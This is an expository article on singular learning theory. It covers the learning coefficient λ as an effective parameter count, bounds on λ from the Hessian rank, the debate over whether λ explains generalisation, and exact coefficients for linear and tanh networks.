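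Lau and colleagues apply the formula to the neighbourhood of a single minimum, which has its own loss and local coefficient. The neighbourhood with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability, so a Bayesian learner trades fit against complexity. Suppose one minimum's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, but its coefficient is 10 lower. Ignoring smaller terms, the posterior favours this minimum while 0.01n is less than 10 log n, which holds up to about 9,100 data points. With more data, it favours the minimum with the better fit. When two minima fit equally well, the one with the smaller coefficient becomes relatively more probable as n grows. In the three-weight network, a hundredfold increase in data makes the line b = c = 0 about ten times less probable relative to the plane a = 0.

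### Why 2λ is a parameter count

A Bayesian learner predicts the next data point by averaging the predictions of all parameters, weighted by the posterior. We can measure its excess prediction error as the average amount by which its log loss exceeds that of the true distribution. The probability of n + 1 data points equals the probability of the first n times the predicted probability of the next one. The log loss on the next point is therefore the amount by which the free energy grows. If the model can represent the truth, the growth of the fit term is on average what the true distribution itself would lose. The remaining growth is

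λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n.

A regular model with d parameters has an expected excess error of d/(2n) after n data points, so each parameter adds 1/(2n). In a singular model, each effective parameter adds the same amount. The linear network from the previous section has 26 weights but an effective count of 14, so its expected excess error after 10,000 data points is 0.0007, compared with 0.0013 for a regular model with 26 parameters.

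The count has a similar meaning in data compression. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes a code for regular models that first specifies a parameter from a grid with points about 1/√n apart, then encodes the data using that parameter. Specifying the parameter takes about ½ log n per dimension. A singular model has a larger volume of nearly optimal parameters, so a shorter description is often enough, and λ log n replaces ½d log n.

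Muta and Imaizumi looked for a reason to count parameters in this way that does not assume Bayesian learning. They considered the loss functions that a network produces for parameters near a best one, where each parameter has its own loss on every possible data point. They then asked how many of these functions one must pick so that every other one is within a distance τ of a picked one. For a regular model with d parameters, this number grows as (1/τ)^d. They prove that it is at most

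(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ),

where C and ρ are positive constants, so 2λ again replaces d. But the bound holds only for τ greater than ρ, and therefore does not describe the limit of small τ. It could not hold in that limit for every network. In the one-weight network f(x) = w²x learning zero, 2λ is 1/2, yet the number of functions needed grows as 1/τ.

Murfet and colleagues call 2λ "the only geometrically meaningful" count of effective parameters near a true parameter, though it may not be a whole number. They also note that the prediction theorem's error of λ/n applies to a learner that averages over the posterior, but in practice people train a network to a single parameter. The maximum-likelihood parameter has an expected error of C/n, where the constant C equals λ in a regular model but is generally larger in a singular one.

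The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the truth. Watanabe's extension to models that cannot requires relatively finite variance, which means that when a parameter is only slightly worse than the best one on average, the difference between their losses also varies little across data points. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data. Pepin Lehalleur adds that the loss of a ReLU network is only piecewise analytic, and that researchers usually ignore this because the theory seems to work well in experiments.

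The coefficient depends on both the model and the true function. If the target of the three-weight network is (x, 0) instead of zero, the loss becomes (ab − 1)² + a²c². The weight a can no longer be zero at a minimum, so the loss constrains two directions at every minimum and the effective parameter count rises from one to two. In experiments with small networks, Murfet and colleagues likewise found that λ was lower when the true function was simpler.

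### Does λ explain generalisation?

These results may explain why a network with more parameters than data points can generalise, or predict well on new data. Such a network may have few effective parameters, and Bayesian learning favours minima with few of them. Joar Skalse rejects this explanation in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others who work on the theory replied in the comments.

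Part of the disagreement is about how much data the theory needs. Skalse asks why a network with 500,000 parameters recognises new handwritten digits after training on only 50,000 images. The same network can often fit random labels, so it is flexible enough to overfit even if some of its parameters are redundant. Watanabe's theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already guarantees that a learner of limited capacity does about as well as it can. Foré answers in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that λ/n is more informative than the classical guarantees, because it gives the average error for a particular truth rather than a worst-case bound. This is an advantage, but it does not tell us how much data the formula needs. Murfet considers that an empirical question and reports that the free energy formula has worked surprisingly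 well on small data sets in toy models. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* gives a counterexample, a tanh network with 256 parameters for which λ describes learning only once the data set is astronomically large.

Skalse's main objection is that a low λ does not have to mean a simple function. The example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of the form

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

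to the single data point (1, 1). Skalse argues that more directions leave the function unchanged around x⁴ than around simpler solutions, so the learner prefers x⁴.

The normal crossing rule does not support this, because it gives λ = 5/2 for every target polynomial. If the inputs take at least five different values, the population loss for a given target is, up to constant factors, the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. The coefficients have no parameters in common, so their contributions to λ add. Each contributes 1/2, either because its target is nonzero and it acts as an ordinary constrained direction, or because its target is zero and its squared error is a product of squares. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant function 1 and 7 for x⁴, so the double logarithm term slightly favours the constant.

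Skalse is still right that a preference for low λ cannot by itself explain why networks favour simple functions. Lau and colleagues agree, and they give an example that does establish the point. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the error is proportional to 1 − w, so f₁ has λ = 1/2. Near w = 0 the error is proportional to w⁸ and the loss to w¹⁶, so f₂ has λ = 1/16. A Bayesian learner using this model therefore favours the lookup table. Lau and colleagues conclude that λ measures how complex a function is for a particular model to implement.

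The replies under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argue that neural networks differ from such artificial models. One notes that the polynomial learner has the same freedoms at every parameter, whereas a network gains freedoms when its function becomes simpler. A ReLU network with one input computes a line with bends. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the bend between them disappears from the function, and changing its position no longer affects any output. Another reply considers data from a network with three hidden units and a learner with four. The spare unit gives the learner extra freedom, so λ is lower than it would be if the data needed all four units. Similarly, the linear network with 26 weights has an effective count of 14 when the target needs one hidden unit and 22 when it needs both.

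Skalse accepts that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but replies that this is a further fact about networks that doesn't follow from the general theory. The linear example supports both sides, since the count falls for the simpler target, but only because this architecture represents simple targets with spare units.

Skalse also calls the theory's error guarantee a "Bayesian sleight of hand". The learner's prior over parameters and the way parameters determine functions make some functions more probable than others before any data arrive. Skalse argues that good average performance under this built-in prior is of little use unless the prior suits real problems. This criticism does not quite fit the theorem, which gives an error of λ/n for each truth the model can represent, not an average over truths. But λ is small only for some truths, and the theorem does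 not imply that real problems are among them.

A more common objection is that people train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Skalse does not share this objection, because experiments suggest that gradient descent finds a given function about as often as Bayesian sampling would. Murfet thinks the two methods differ more than Skalse believes. Levine says a central open question is whether the theory's geometric account also predicts which solutions gradient descent reaches.

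In reply, Murfet separates two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, when BIC would reject it. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining this, apart from doubts about finite data and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Murfet agrees that the theory does not yet explain this, and that some introductory writing has given readers the impression that it does. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

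Skalse's own explanation is that randomly chosen network parameters are exponentially more likely to give a simple function than a complex one, and that training is roughly like choosing at random among the parameters that fit the data. Another commenter objects that any learner with a simple enough rule for turning parameters into functions must give complex functions low probability. This is also true of polynomial fitting, which often generalises badly, so the argument does not explain why neural networks do better.

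## What the Hessian rank proves about the learning coefficient

Finding λ exactly requires a resolution of singularities, which is impractical for most networks. The Hessian rank r takes only linear algebra to compute. It does not determine λ, but at any minimum of an analytic loss with d parameters it confines λ to an interval:

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

The effective parameter count 2λ therefore lies between r and (r + d)/2. Each direction with a positive eigenvalue counts as one parameter, and the flat directions average at most half a parameter each.

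### The lower bound

The lower bound holds because higher-order terms cannot loosen the directions that the Hessian constrains. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) sketched the proof in a footnote to *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, and Muta and Imaizumi later worked it out in full. The main tool is the splitting lemma, a result of René Thom's. Near a minimum, it provides smooth coordinates (u, v), where u has r components and v has d − r, such that

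K = ‖u‖² + R(v).

The remainder R is never negative, and its first and second derivatives are zero at the minimum. We can construct these coordinates in four steps:

1. Rotate the axes so that x contains the r directions with positive eigenvalues and y contains the flat directions.
2. Hold y fixed at a small value and vary x. The loss still curves upwards in every x direction, so it has exactly one lowest point nearby, at x = σ(y). By the implicit function theorem, σ is smooth.
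3. Let R(y) = K(σ(y), y) be the loss at this lowest point. It cannot be negative, because K is zero at the minimum and no lower nearby.
4. Measure x from σ(y). The rest of the loss is a quadratic form in x − σ(y), with a matrix B that varies from point to point but stays positive definite. Multiplying x − σ(y) by the square root of B gives u, and the quadratic form becomes ‖u‖².

This amounts to completing the square for a general function. The points x = σ(y) form the floor of a valley, and R is the height of the floor.

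Because R is never negative, every parameter with K below ε also has ‖u‖² below ε. These values of u lie in a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(r/2), and v stays within the neighbourhood. The low-loss volume is therefore at most a constant times ε^(r/2), so λ is at least r/2. The change of coordinates has a smooth inverse, so it does not affect λ.

We can also get an exact formula, λ = r/2 + λ_R, where λ_R is the learning coefficient of R. It holds because u and v appear in separate terms, so their exponents add, a rule Wang and colleagues take from Watanabe's textbook. For an analytic loss, λ_R is zero only if R is zero everywhere near the minimum. So λ equals r/2 exactly when the minima form a smooth surface of dimension d − r, and is larger in every other case.

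### The upper bound

Bushnaq (2024), in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, proved the upper bound by rescaling the Bayesian integral Z. The same argument is shorter in terms of volume. With x and y as in step 1, we first show that near the minimum

K ≤ C(|x|² + |y|⁴)

for some constant C, by going through the terms of the Taylor expansion:

- The second-order terms involve only x, so they are at most a constant times |x|².
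- Higher-order terms with two or more factors of x, such as x³ and x²y, are smaller than |x|² near the minimum.
- Cubic terms in y alone must vanish, because the leading power along any straight line through a minimum is even.
- Terms with one factor of x and two or more factors of y are at most a constant times |x||y|². This is of the same order as the terms we keep, because (|x| − |y|²)² ≥ 0 implies |x||y|² ≤ ½(|x|² + |y|⁴).
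- The remaining terms involve only y and have order four or higher, so they are at most a constant times |y|⁴.

The parameters with |x| below a small multiple of ε^(1/2) and |y| below a small multiple of ε^(1/4) all have loss below ε, and they fill a volume proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d − r)/4). The low-loss volume cannot shrink faster than this, so λ is at most r/2 + (d − r)/4.

The bound is tighter because the cubic terms vanish. If they could be nonzero, |y| could only extend to order ε^(1/3), and the bound would weaken to r/2 + (d − r)/3. Bushnaq originally published this weaker bound, and Dmitry Vaintrob spotted the improvement.

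Bushnaq could not find the upper bound in earlier work, but an equivalent result existed. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, credits Lin with the same bound, (d + r)/4, for losses that are sums of squared functions.

### How tight the bounds are

The gap between the bounds is (d − r)/4, so they are useful when the rank r is a large fraction of the parameter count d. With 1,000 parameters and rank 900, λ lies between 450 and 475. With rank 100, it lies between 50 and 275, so the effective parameter count, 2λ, could be anywhere from 100 to 550. Trained networks are usually closer to the low-rank case.

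No formula that uses only r and d can give tighter bounds. A loss that is a sum of r squares and does not depend on the other parameters has λ = r/2, the lower bound. If we add the fourth power of each remaining parameter, the rank stays the same and λ rises to the upper bound. The origin of the cross also reaches the upper bound, with r = 0, d = 2 and λ = 1/2.

We need to know more about R to narrow the interval. If all its fourth-order terms vanish, its fifth-order terms must vanish too, for the same reason as the cubic terms did. R is then at most a constant times |v|⁶, and the upper bound falls to r/2 + (d − r)/6. With 1,000 parameters and rank 100, the bound falls from 275 to 200. If the sixth-order terms also vanish, the denominator becomes 8 and the bound is 162.5. Bushnaq proposes the same sequence using the loss's own terms in the flat directions. Using R covers more cases. For example,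 (x − y²)² has a fourth-order term in y, but its R is zero.

The lower bound stays below the upper bound because R may begin at fourth order in one direction and be zero in all the others, in which case the flat directions add only 1/4 to λ. Bushnaq considers the computation needed to handle higher derivatives the main obstacle to making such refinements practical.

### Leaving out the free directions

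Free directions that come with the architecture are easier to use. Suppose we can choose coordinates so that the loss does not depend on g of them. Those coordinates add nothing to λ, so we can apply the upper bound to the other d − g:

λ ≤ (d − g + r)/4.

For example, the network f(x) = a²bx² has a loss proportional to a⁴b² when the target is zero. At the minimum a = 0, b = 1, the Hessian is zero and the original upper bound is 1/2. If we replace the coordinate a with a√b, the loss is proportional to the fourth power of the new coordinate and does not depend on b, so the bound drops to 1/4, the true value of λ. In a transformer, an attention head of width 64 with full-rank query and key matrices has 4,096 free directions, so leaving them out lowers the upper bound by 1,024 per head.

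Graziani proves this version of the bound for polynomial networks, whose activation function is a power, at parameters where the architecture has not degenerated into a smaller one. The note also shows that λ is exactly half the rank if every parameter that reproduces the target has the highest rank the architecture can reach. A small enough change in the parameters cannot lower the rank, and it cannot raise a rank that is already the highest, so the rank is constant nearby. We can then choose coordinates so that the outputs depend on only r of them, which makes R zero.

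The functions a polynomial network can compute form a geometric set, and λ is not necessarily lower at the singular points of this set. In one of Graziani's examples, three separate families of parameters compute the same function, which is a singular point. Eight parameters remain after removing the free directions, and the rank is eight throughout all three families, so λ is 4, the same as at a typical function. Branches that meet only in the space of functions do not affect λ, because near any one parameter the network follows a single branch. On the two-weight network's cross, by contrast, the valleys meet in parameter space.

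### Tests on small networks

Muta and Imaizumi compared the rank with λ in the linear network described earlier, which has 3 inputs, 2 hidden units, 10 outputs and 26 weights. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression. The target needs only one hidden unit, so the other can be idle. The three minima they chose all compute the target function and differ in which of the idle unit's weights are zero. The table adds the upper bound to their values:

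| Idle unit's non-zero weights | Hessian rank | Lower bound | Upper bound | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing only | 14 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Incoming only | 21 | 10.5 | 11.75 | 10.5 |
| None | 12 | 6 | 9.5 | 7 |

When the idle unit has non-zero weights on one side, the nearby minima form a smooth surface and λ is half the rank. When all its weights are zero, two such surfaces meet. R then consists of the products described earlier, of the unit's two incoming weights with its nine outgoing weights, and these products add 1 to λ. The 12 squares and these 11 weights use only 23 of the 26 coordinates, so leaving out the other three lowers the upper bound from 9.5 to 8.75.

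A nearby minimum gives a tighter upper bound. If we give the idle unit very small non-zero outgoing weights and keep its incoming weights at zero, the network is still at a minimum, and λ is 7 there. Every ball around the original minimum, where all the idle unit's weights are zero, contains such points. The coefficient of a ball is the smallest local coefficient among the equally good minima inside it, so λ at the original minimum is at most 7. Together with the lower bound, this puts λ between 6 and 7.

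Muta and Imaizumi also tested a linear network with layers of 5, 3, 2 and 1 units and a target of zero. At each of three minima, one weight matrix was zero. The Hessian rank was 2 when this was the output matrix, 3 when it was the middle one and 5 when it was the input matrix. Their formula gives λ = 1, 1.5 and 2.5 (the paper misprints the first value as 1/2). These values equal the lower bound, which is half the rank, while the upper bounds for the network's 23 weights are much higher, at 6.25, 6.5 and 7.

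For non-linear networks, they had to estimate λ by sampling nearby parameters. They used three networks, each with three inputs and one output, again with a target of zero. The first had one hidden layer of 5 units, the second had one of 10, and the third had five layers with 3 to 7 units. For each network, they built five parameter settings that compute zero. In each setting, they set either the incoming or the outgoing weights of every unit in the last hidden layer to zero and chose the remaining weights at random.

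With GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, the number of large eigenvalues stayed roughly below the estimated 2λ, with some fluctuations. This only weakly confirms the inequality, because the eigenvalues fell gradually and the number counted as "large" depended on judgement. Muta and Imaizumi suggest using 2λ to decide how many eigenvalues to treat as non-zero, which is safe only if the estimate of λ is not too low.

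With ReLU, the results did not clearly support the bound. The theorem requires an analytic loss, so it does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero. In four of the five settings, some units have zero incoming weights, which puts them at the kink on every input. The network's output then has no derivative with respect to those weights, so the usual expression for the Hessian does not apply. The experiment therefore does not show that the rank and λ are unrelated in ReLU networks, but we cannot assume the bound holds for them.

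### Measuring the rank of a trained network

Counting only the eigenvalues above a cutoff can miss small positive ones and underestimate the rank r. Using too few inputs can also underestimate it. An underestimate of r still gives a valid lower bound on λ, but it can make the upper bound too low. For the recurrent networks that Huang and colleagues trained, with 4,611 parameters each, the bounds depend heavily on how flatness is defined. With the strictest definition, 37% of the directions were flat, and the bounds give an effective count between about 2,900 and 3,800. With the loosest, 99% were flat, and the same formulas give a range from 46 to about 2,300, which does not overlap the first.

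For larger networks, even counting the eigenvalues above a cutoff is difficult. Wang and colleagues tried to count them throughout the training of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters. They approximated a step function by a polynomial p that is close to 1 above the cutoff and close to 0 below it. Applying p to the Hessian H turns each eigenvalue into roughly 1 or 0, so the sum of the diagonal entries of p(H) is approximately the number of eigenvalues above the cutoff. They estimated this sum as zᵀp(H)z, where z is a random vector with entries of 1 and −1. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without storing the whole matrix, so this estimate is feasible for millions of parameters.

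Wang and colleagues found no gap in the eigenvalues that suggested a natural cutoff, so they tried two. One was fixed at 500, when the largest eigenvalue during training was about 5,000, and the other was 7% of the current largest eigenvalue. The two cutoffs gave different curves, and neither reliably showed the stages of training that had appeared in estimates of λ and in the model's behaviour. They call the results inconclusive because they could not tell whether the rank itself or their estimate of it was at fault. One remedy they propose is to choose the cutoff by how well the model performs after dropping all smaller eigenvalues, which is close to the behavioural recovery rank.

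### Bounds that do not assume Bayesian learning

Muta and Imaizumi use the lower bound to connect λ with generalisation for any training method. They start from the earlier covering bound, which bounds the number of loss functions needed for every loss function near a best parameter to be within τ of one of them. They assume that the loss on individual data points varies little in directions where the average loss is flat. More precisely, they assume that the covariance matrix of the loss gradient across data points is at most a constant times the Hessian. The derivative of the loss along a flat direction must then be zero on every data point.

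Within a ball of radius δ, moving along the flat directions therefore changes the loss on any data point by at most ρ, which is of order δ². Larger differences can come only from the r directions with positive eigenvalues, so covering a ball in r dimensions is enough. If A limits how fast the loss on a data point changes in those directions, the number of functions needed is at most

(1 + 2A/(τ − ρ))^r for τ > ρ.

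In the last step of the proof, Muta and Imaizumi replace the exponent r with 2λ, which is valid because r is at most 2λ but weakens the bound. For the linear network whose idle weights are all zero, this raises the exponent from 12 to 14. The theorem shows that a low λ limits the variety of nearby loss functions, but only because a low λ forces the rank to be low. It therefore gives no reason to prefer λ to the rank as a measure of complexity.

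From the covering bound they derive a limit on the gap between training and population loss. Let B be the largest loss on any single data point in the ball. With probability at least 1 − e^(−nη²/(2B²)), every parameter in the ball satisfies

population loss ≤ training loss + 96√(2λAB/n) + Cδ² + η.

The inequality holds for all parameters in the ball at once, so it applies to a network trained by gradient descent as well as to one drawn from a posterior. But it applies only if training ends inside the ball, which the theorem does not guarantee. The ball must also surround a parameter that predicts as well as any function could. Finally, the term Cδ² does not shrink with more data.

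The constants make the bound too large to be useful for small data sets. With λ = 7, A = B = 1 and 10,000 data points, the square-root term is about 3.6, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The term falls below 1 only after about 129,000 data points. Smooth changes of coordinates leave λ the same, but rescaling the weights can change A and C, because they come from derivatives with respect to the parameters. Muta and Imaizumi nevertheless present the whole bound as unaffected by smooth changes of coordinates if we choose δ again.

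They also argue that the bound favours minima with a lower λ, in line with experiments in which such solutions generalised better. In the linear network, with the same constants, the square-root term is 22% larger around the minimum where the idle unit has only incoming weights than around the one where it has only outgoing weights. The network computes the same function at both minima and has the same population loss. The terms differ because the bound must hold for every parameter in the ball, and more directions change the function around the minimum with the higher λ.

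## Networks whose count is known exactly

The Hessian rank usually narrows λ only to a wide interval, and finding the exact value takes a separate proof for each family of networks. Mathematicians have proofs for linear networks of any depth, for tanh networks with one input, and for a few small or specially built networks.

### Linear networks with one hidden layer

Take a network with p inputs, H hidden units, k outputs and no activation functions, and let the target be zero. If W₁ contains the hidden units' incoming weights and W₂ their outgoing weights, the minima are the pairs of matrices with W₂W₁ = 0. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe found the exact learning coefficient in 2005. As Aoyagi (2008) restates their theorem in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, the effective parameter count is

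2λ = min [ sp + (k − s)(H − s) ],

where s runs over the whole numbers from 0 to the smaller of k and H.

The expression in brackets is the number of constraints needed to give W₂ rank s and keep the outputs at zero. Restricting W₂ to rank s takes (k − s)(H − s) constraints and leaves the outputs responding to only s directions in the hidden layer. W₁ must then send no signal into those s directions, which takes p constraints for each.

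For example, let p, H and k all be 10, which gives 200 weights. Setting either matrix to zero takes 100 constraints. Using s = 5 takes only 75, of which 25 limit W₂ to rank five and 50 restrict the output of W₁ to the five hidden directions that W₂ maps to zero. No other value of s gives fewer, so the effective count is 75.

A single 10 × 10 matrix can compute the same functions, and that model is regular, with 100 effective parameters. Adding the hidden layer therefore doubles the number of weights but lowers the number of effective parameters by a quarter, because more settings of the weights give outputs near zero.

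As the hidden layer gets wider, the count rises until it reaches pk, the number of entries in the matrix that the network computes. With 10 inputs and 10 outputs, the count is 10 for one hidden unit, 44 for five, 75 for ten and 94 for fifteen. It reaches 100 at nineteen units and stays there, although every further unit adds 20 weights.

If the target is a matrix of rank q, at least q hidden units have to carry signal. The count is then

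2λ = q(p + k − q) + min [ s(p − q) + (k − q − s)(H − q − s) ],

where s now runs from 0 to the smaller of k − q and H − q. The first term is the Hessian rank of a network with exactly q hidden units. The second is the count for a smaller network, with q fewer units in every layer, that learns zero. In the 26-weight network used to test the Hessian bounds, these terms are 12 and 2. In the network with ten units in each layer, the count rises from 75 for the zero target to 94 for a target of rank five and 100 for one of rank ten.

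These formulas give the global coefficient. Lau and colleagues do not expect local coefficients to differ much between the minima of a linear network, but say they are not certain. In the example with 200 weights, if W₁ is zero and W₂ is invertible, all 100 entries of W₁ are constrained, so the local count is 100, compared with a global count of 75.

### Deeper linear networks

Aoyagi extended the theorem to any number of layers in 2024. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates the result and adds biases. We can compute the count in three steps:

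1. Subtract the target's rank q from the width of every layer, counting the inputs and outputs as layers.
2. Select the two smallest of these numbers. Let S be the sum of the selected numbers and ℓ one less than how many there are. Keep adding the next smallest number as long as it is no larger than S/ℓ, updating S and ℓ each time.
3. Let Q be the sum of the squares of the selected numbers and a the remainder when S is divided by ℓ. Then

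2λ = q(p + k − q) + ½(S²/ℓ − Q) + a(ℓ − a)/(2ℓ).

The multiplicity is m = a(ℓ − a) + 1. For networks in which every layer has width 10 and the target is zero, the formulas give:

| Weight matrices | Weights | Effective count 2λ | Multiplicity m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 75 | 1 |
| 3 | 300 | 67 | 3 |
| 5 | 500 | 60 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 55 | 1 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 55 | 101 |

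The count falls with depth until there are as many matrices as units in a layer, and then stays at 55. Further layers raise only the multiplicity. With 20 matrices and 10,000 data points, the log log n term in the free energy formula is 222, compared with 253 for the λ log n term, so λ alone is a poor guide to the free energy at this data size.

Lau and colleagues applied the theorem to randomly generated networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths between 100 and 2,000. They too found that λ fell with depth even though the number of weights grew. Aoyagi presents this as one theoretical reason deep linear networks work well, since a Bayesian learner's excess prediction error is about λ/n.

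The advantage depends on the widths and on the target. Step 2 leaves out wide layers, so they have no effect on the count. With 10 inputs, 10 outputs and a target of zero, the count is 100 at any depth if every hidden layer has at least 20 units. Depth also doesn't help when the target has the highest possible rank, which means q equals the width of the narrowest layer. The count is then q(p + k − q), whatever the number of layers. Singh and colleagues found the same value for the Hessian rank at a perfect fit.

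Biases add one effective parameter for each output. The biases of hidden units add none, because the output biases can absorb their effect. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) notes that the theorem assumes the target is linear and that the network can represent it, but still treats deep linear networks as a useful toy model for deep learning.

Aoyagi also extends the formula to networks that end in a softmax, the function that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities. Adding the same number to every output does not change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between outputs. A linear network with ten outputs followed by a softmax therefore has the same count as one with nine outputs and no softmax.

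For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi groups the units that are active on the same inputs and adds up the linear coefficients of the groups. A unit in a group of its own, with non-zero incoming and outgoing weights, contributes one less than its total number of weights and biases, because multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. A unit with 10 inputs and 10 outputs has 21 parameters, so it contributes 20 effective parameters.

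This argument keeps the groups fixed while the weights vary. It fails for a unit whose incoming weights and bias are all zero, because making the bias slightly negative can switch the unit off on every input in a bounded range. Such units can occur when the network is larger than the target requires, so the result does not give the count for every minimum of a ReLU network.

### A tanh network that learns zero

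With a smooth non-linear activation function, the count can be a much smaller fraction of the weights. Consider a network with one input, one output, H hidden tanh units and no biases,

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a_H tanh(b_Hx),

and let the target be zero. We can find λ at the origin, where all 2H weights are zero, in five steps:

1. Expand tanh in odd powers: tanh z = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …. For each odd number t, the coefficient of xᵗ in the output is then a constant times P_t = a₁b₁ᵗ + … + a_Hb_Hᵗ. If the inputs take enough different values, the loss near the origin is, up to constant factors, the sum of the squares of the first H of these sums. The later ones vanish whenever the first H do.
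2. Let b₁ be the largest input weight in absolute value, and substitute b_j = b₁b′_j for the others. Each sum becomes P_t = b₁ᵗQ_t, where Q_t = a₁ + a₂b′₂ᵗ + … + a_Hb′_Hᵗ. The substitution multiplies volume by |b₁|^(H−1).
3. If the b′_j are non-zero and differ in size from one another and from 1, the H sums Q_t are independent combinations of the H output weights. We can therefore use them as coordinates in place of the output weights, and the loss behaves like b₁²Q₁² + b₁⁶Q₃² + b₁¹⁰Q₅² + ….
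4. Suppose that b₁ is of size ε^s. All H input weights are then at most this large, which contributes ε^(Hs) to the low-loss volume. To keep the loss below ε, each Q_t must be at most about ε^(1/2 − ts), which is no restriction once ts reaches 1/2. If i of the sums are still restricted, their powers 1, 3, …, 2i − 1 add up to i², so the exponent of the volume is Hs + i/2 − i²s.
5. Choose s to make this exponent as small as possible, because the part of the region that shrinks most slowly determines λ. Raising s lowers the exponent while i² is greater than H and raises it once i² is less than H. The best choice is s = 1/(4i + 2), where i is the largest whole number whose square is at most H.

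Substituting this value of s gives

λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2).

Small input weights occupy little volume themselves, but they add volume by making the network insensitive to its output weights, especially through the higher powers of x. Step 5 balances these two effects.

Step 3 assumes typical values of the b′_j, so the calculation proves only that λ is no larger than this. Parameters for which some of the b′_j coincide could add enough volume to lower λ further. A theorem in Aoyagi's 2008 paper rules this out. It gives the exact coefficient for tanh networks with one input and any number of hidden units and outputs, and it reduces to the same formula when there is one output and the target is zero.

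With 128 hidden units, i is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65, so the network has about 11.3 effective parameters out of 256. When the number of hidden units H is a perfect square, the effective count is exactly √H, so quadrupling H only doubles the count.

Aoyagi's theorem also covers the minima at which the output weights are zero but the input weights are not. The table compares three minima of the network with 128 hidden units, all of which compute zero:

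| Output weights | Input weights | Hessian rank | λ | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | Non-zero, all of different sizes | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| All zero | Non-zero, all of the same size | 1 | 8.22 | 16.4 |
| All zero | All zero | 0 | 5.65 | 11.3 |

The first row describes a typical minimum with zero output weights. Changes to the output weights there have linearly independent effects on the network's output, while changes to the input weights have no effect. The loss therefore grows quadratically in 128 directions and is flat in the other 128, so λ is exactly half the Hessian rank.

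At the origin the Hessian is zero, so the bounds from its rank allow any λ from 0 to 64. Half the rank would estimate λ as 64 at a typical minimum and 0 at the origin, neither of which is close to the network's global coefficient of 5.65. The counterexample in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* is a tanh network of this size.

The same sums P_t appear in other models, such as mixtures of bell curves, which describe data as coming from several groups, each with its own centre and share of the data. If we replace the output weights with shares and the input weights with centres, the loss has the same form, except that it also includes even powers. Because of this similarity, *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection* treats neural networks, mixtures of bell curves and mixtures of binomial distributions together.

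### Upper bounds for other activation functions

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, extends this kind of calculation to any number of inputs and outputs and to a wide range of smooth activation functions. The three layers are the inputs, one hidden layer and the outputs. For a target of zero, the upper bound on 2λ at the origin is a count of constraints. Each constraint has a size, which is the order of a non-zero derivative of the activation function at zero. The count starts with the smallest constraints and continues until their sizes add up to the number of input weights, or until there are as many constraints as output weights. If only part of the last constraint fits within the total, the count includes that fraction of it.

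For a network with one input and one output, we can bound the effective parameter count by adding up the orders of the activation function's non-zero derivatives at zero, lowest first, until the sum reaches the number of hidden units. Each order that fits in full counts as one parameter, and the next counts as a fraction. For tanh, the orders are 1, 3, 5 and so on. With 128 hidden units, the first eleven orders add up to 121, and the remaining 7 is 7/23 of the next order, so the bound is 11.3, which equals the exact count. The function eˣ − 1 has non-zero derivatives of every order, so its bound is higher, at 15.5, which is also the exact count. For swish, a smooth relative of ReLU with orders 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, the bound is 11.8.

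With more inputs, there are more separate functions of each order. For example, x₁³ and x₁²x₂ are different third-order functions. With 128 tanh units and one output, the bound is 36 for two inputs and 128 for ten. Ten inputs give enough low-order functions to have one for every output weight, so the bound is no lower than the count from constraining all the output weights. The small count in the one-input example therefore depends partly on how few different low-order functions the units can produce from a single input.

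If the target needs some of the hidden units, the bound counts all the weights of those units and applies the shopping rule to the spare ones. Spare units can have all their weights at zero, or they can copy the input weight of a unit in use and have zero output weights. For a tanh network with one input and one output, Kurumadani finds that copying gives a count at least as low as setting all the spare weights to zero when there are at most nine spare units, and a higher count when there are more. For example, a network with five hidden units and a target that needs one has 3.67 effective parameters out of 10. The needed unit contributes 2 and the four spare units add 1.67 by copying, compared with 2 if all their weights were zero.

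These bounds are not always exact. For the linear network with ten units in each layer and a zero target, the bound is 100, but the true count is 75. The proof analyzes the loss only near typical values of the input weights, and the lower count comes from special values. Kurumadani identifies studying these special values as the main way to look for tighter bounds.

### When counting dimensions is enough

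The calculation is much easier for a polynomial network that meets Graziani's condition, which requires the Hessian to have the highest possible rank at every parameter setting that reproduces the target. If the target also does not belong to a smaller architecture, the effective count is the number of parameters minus the number of independent symmetries.

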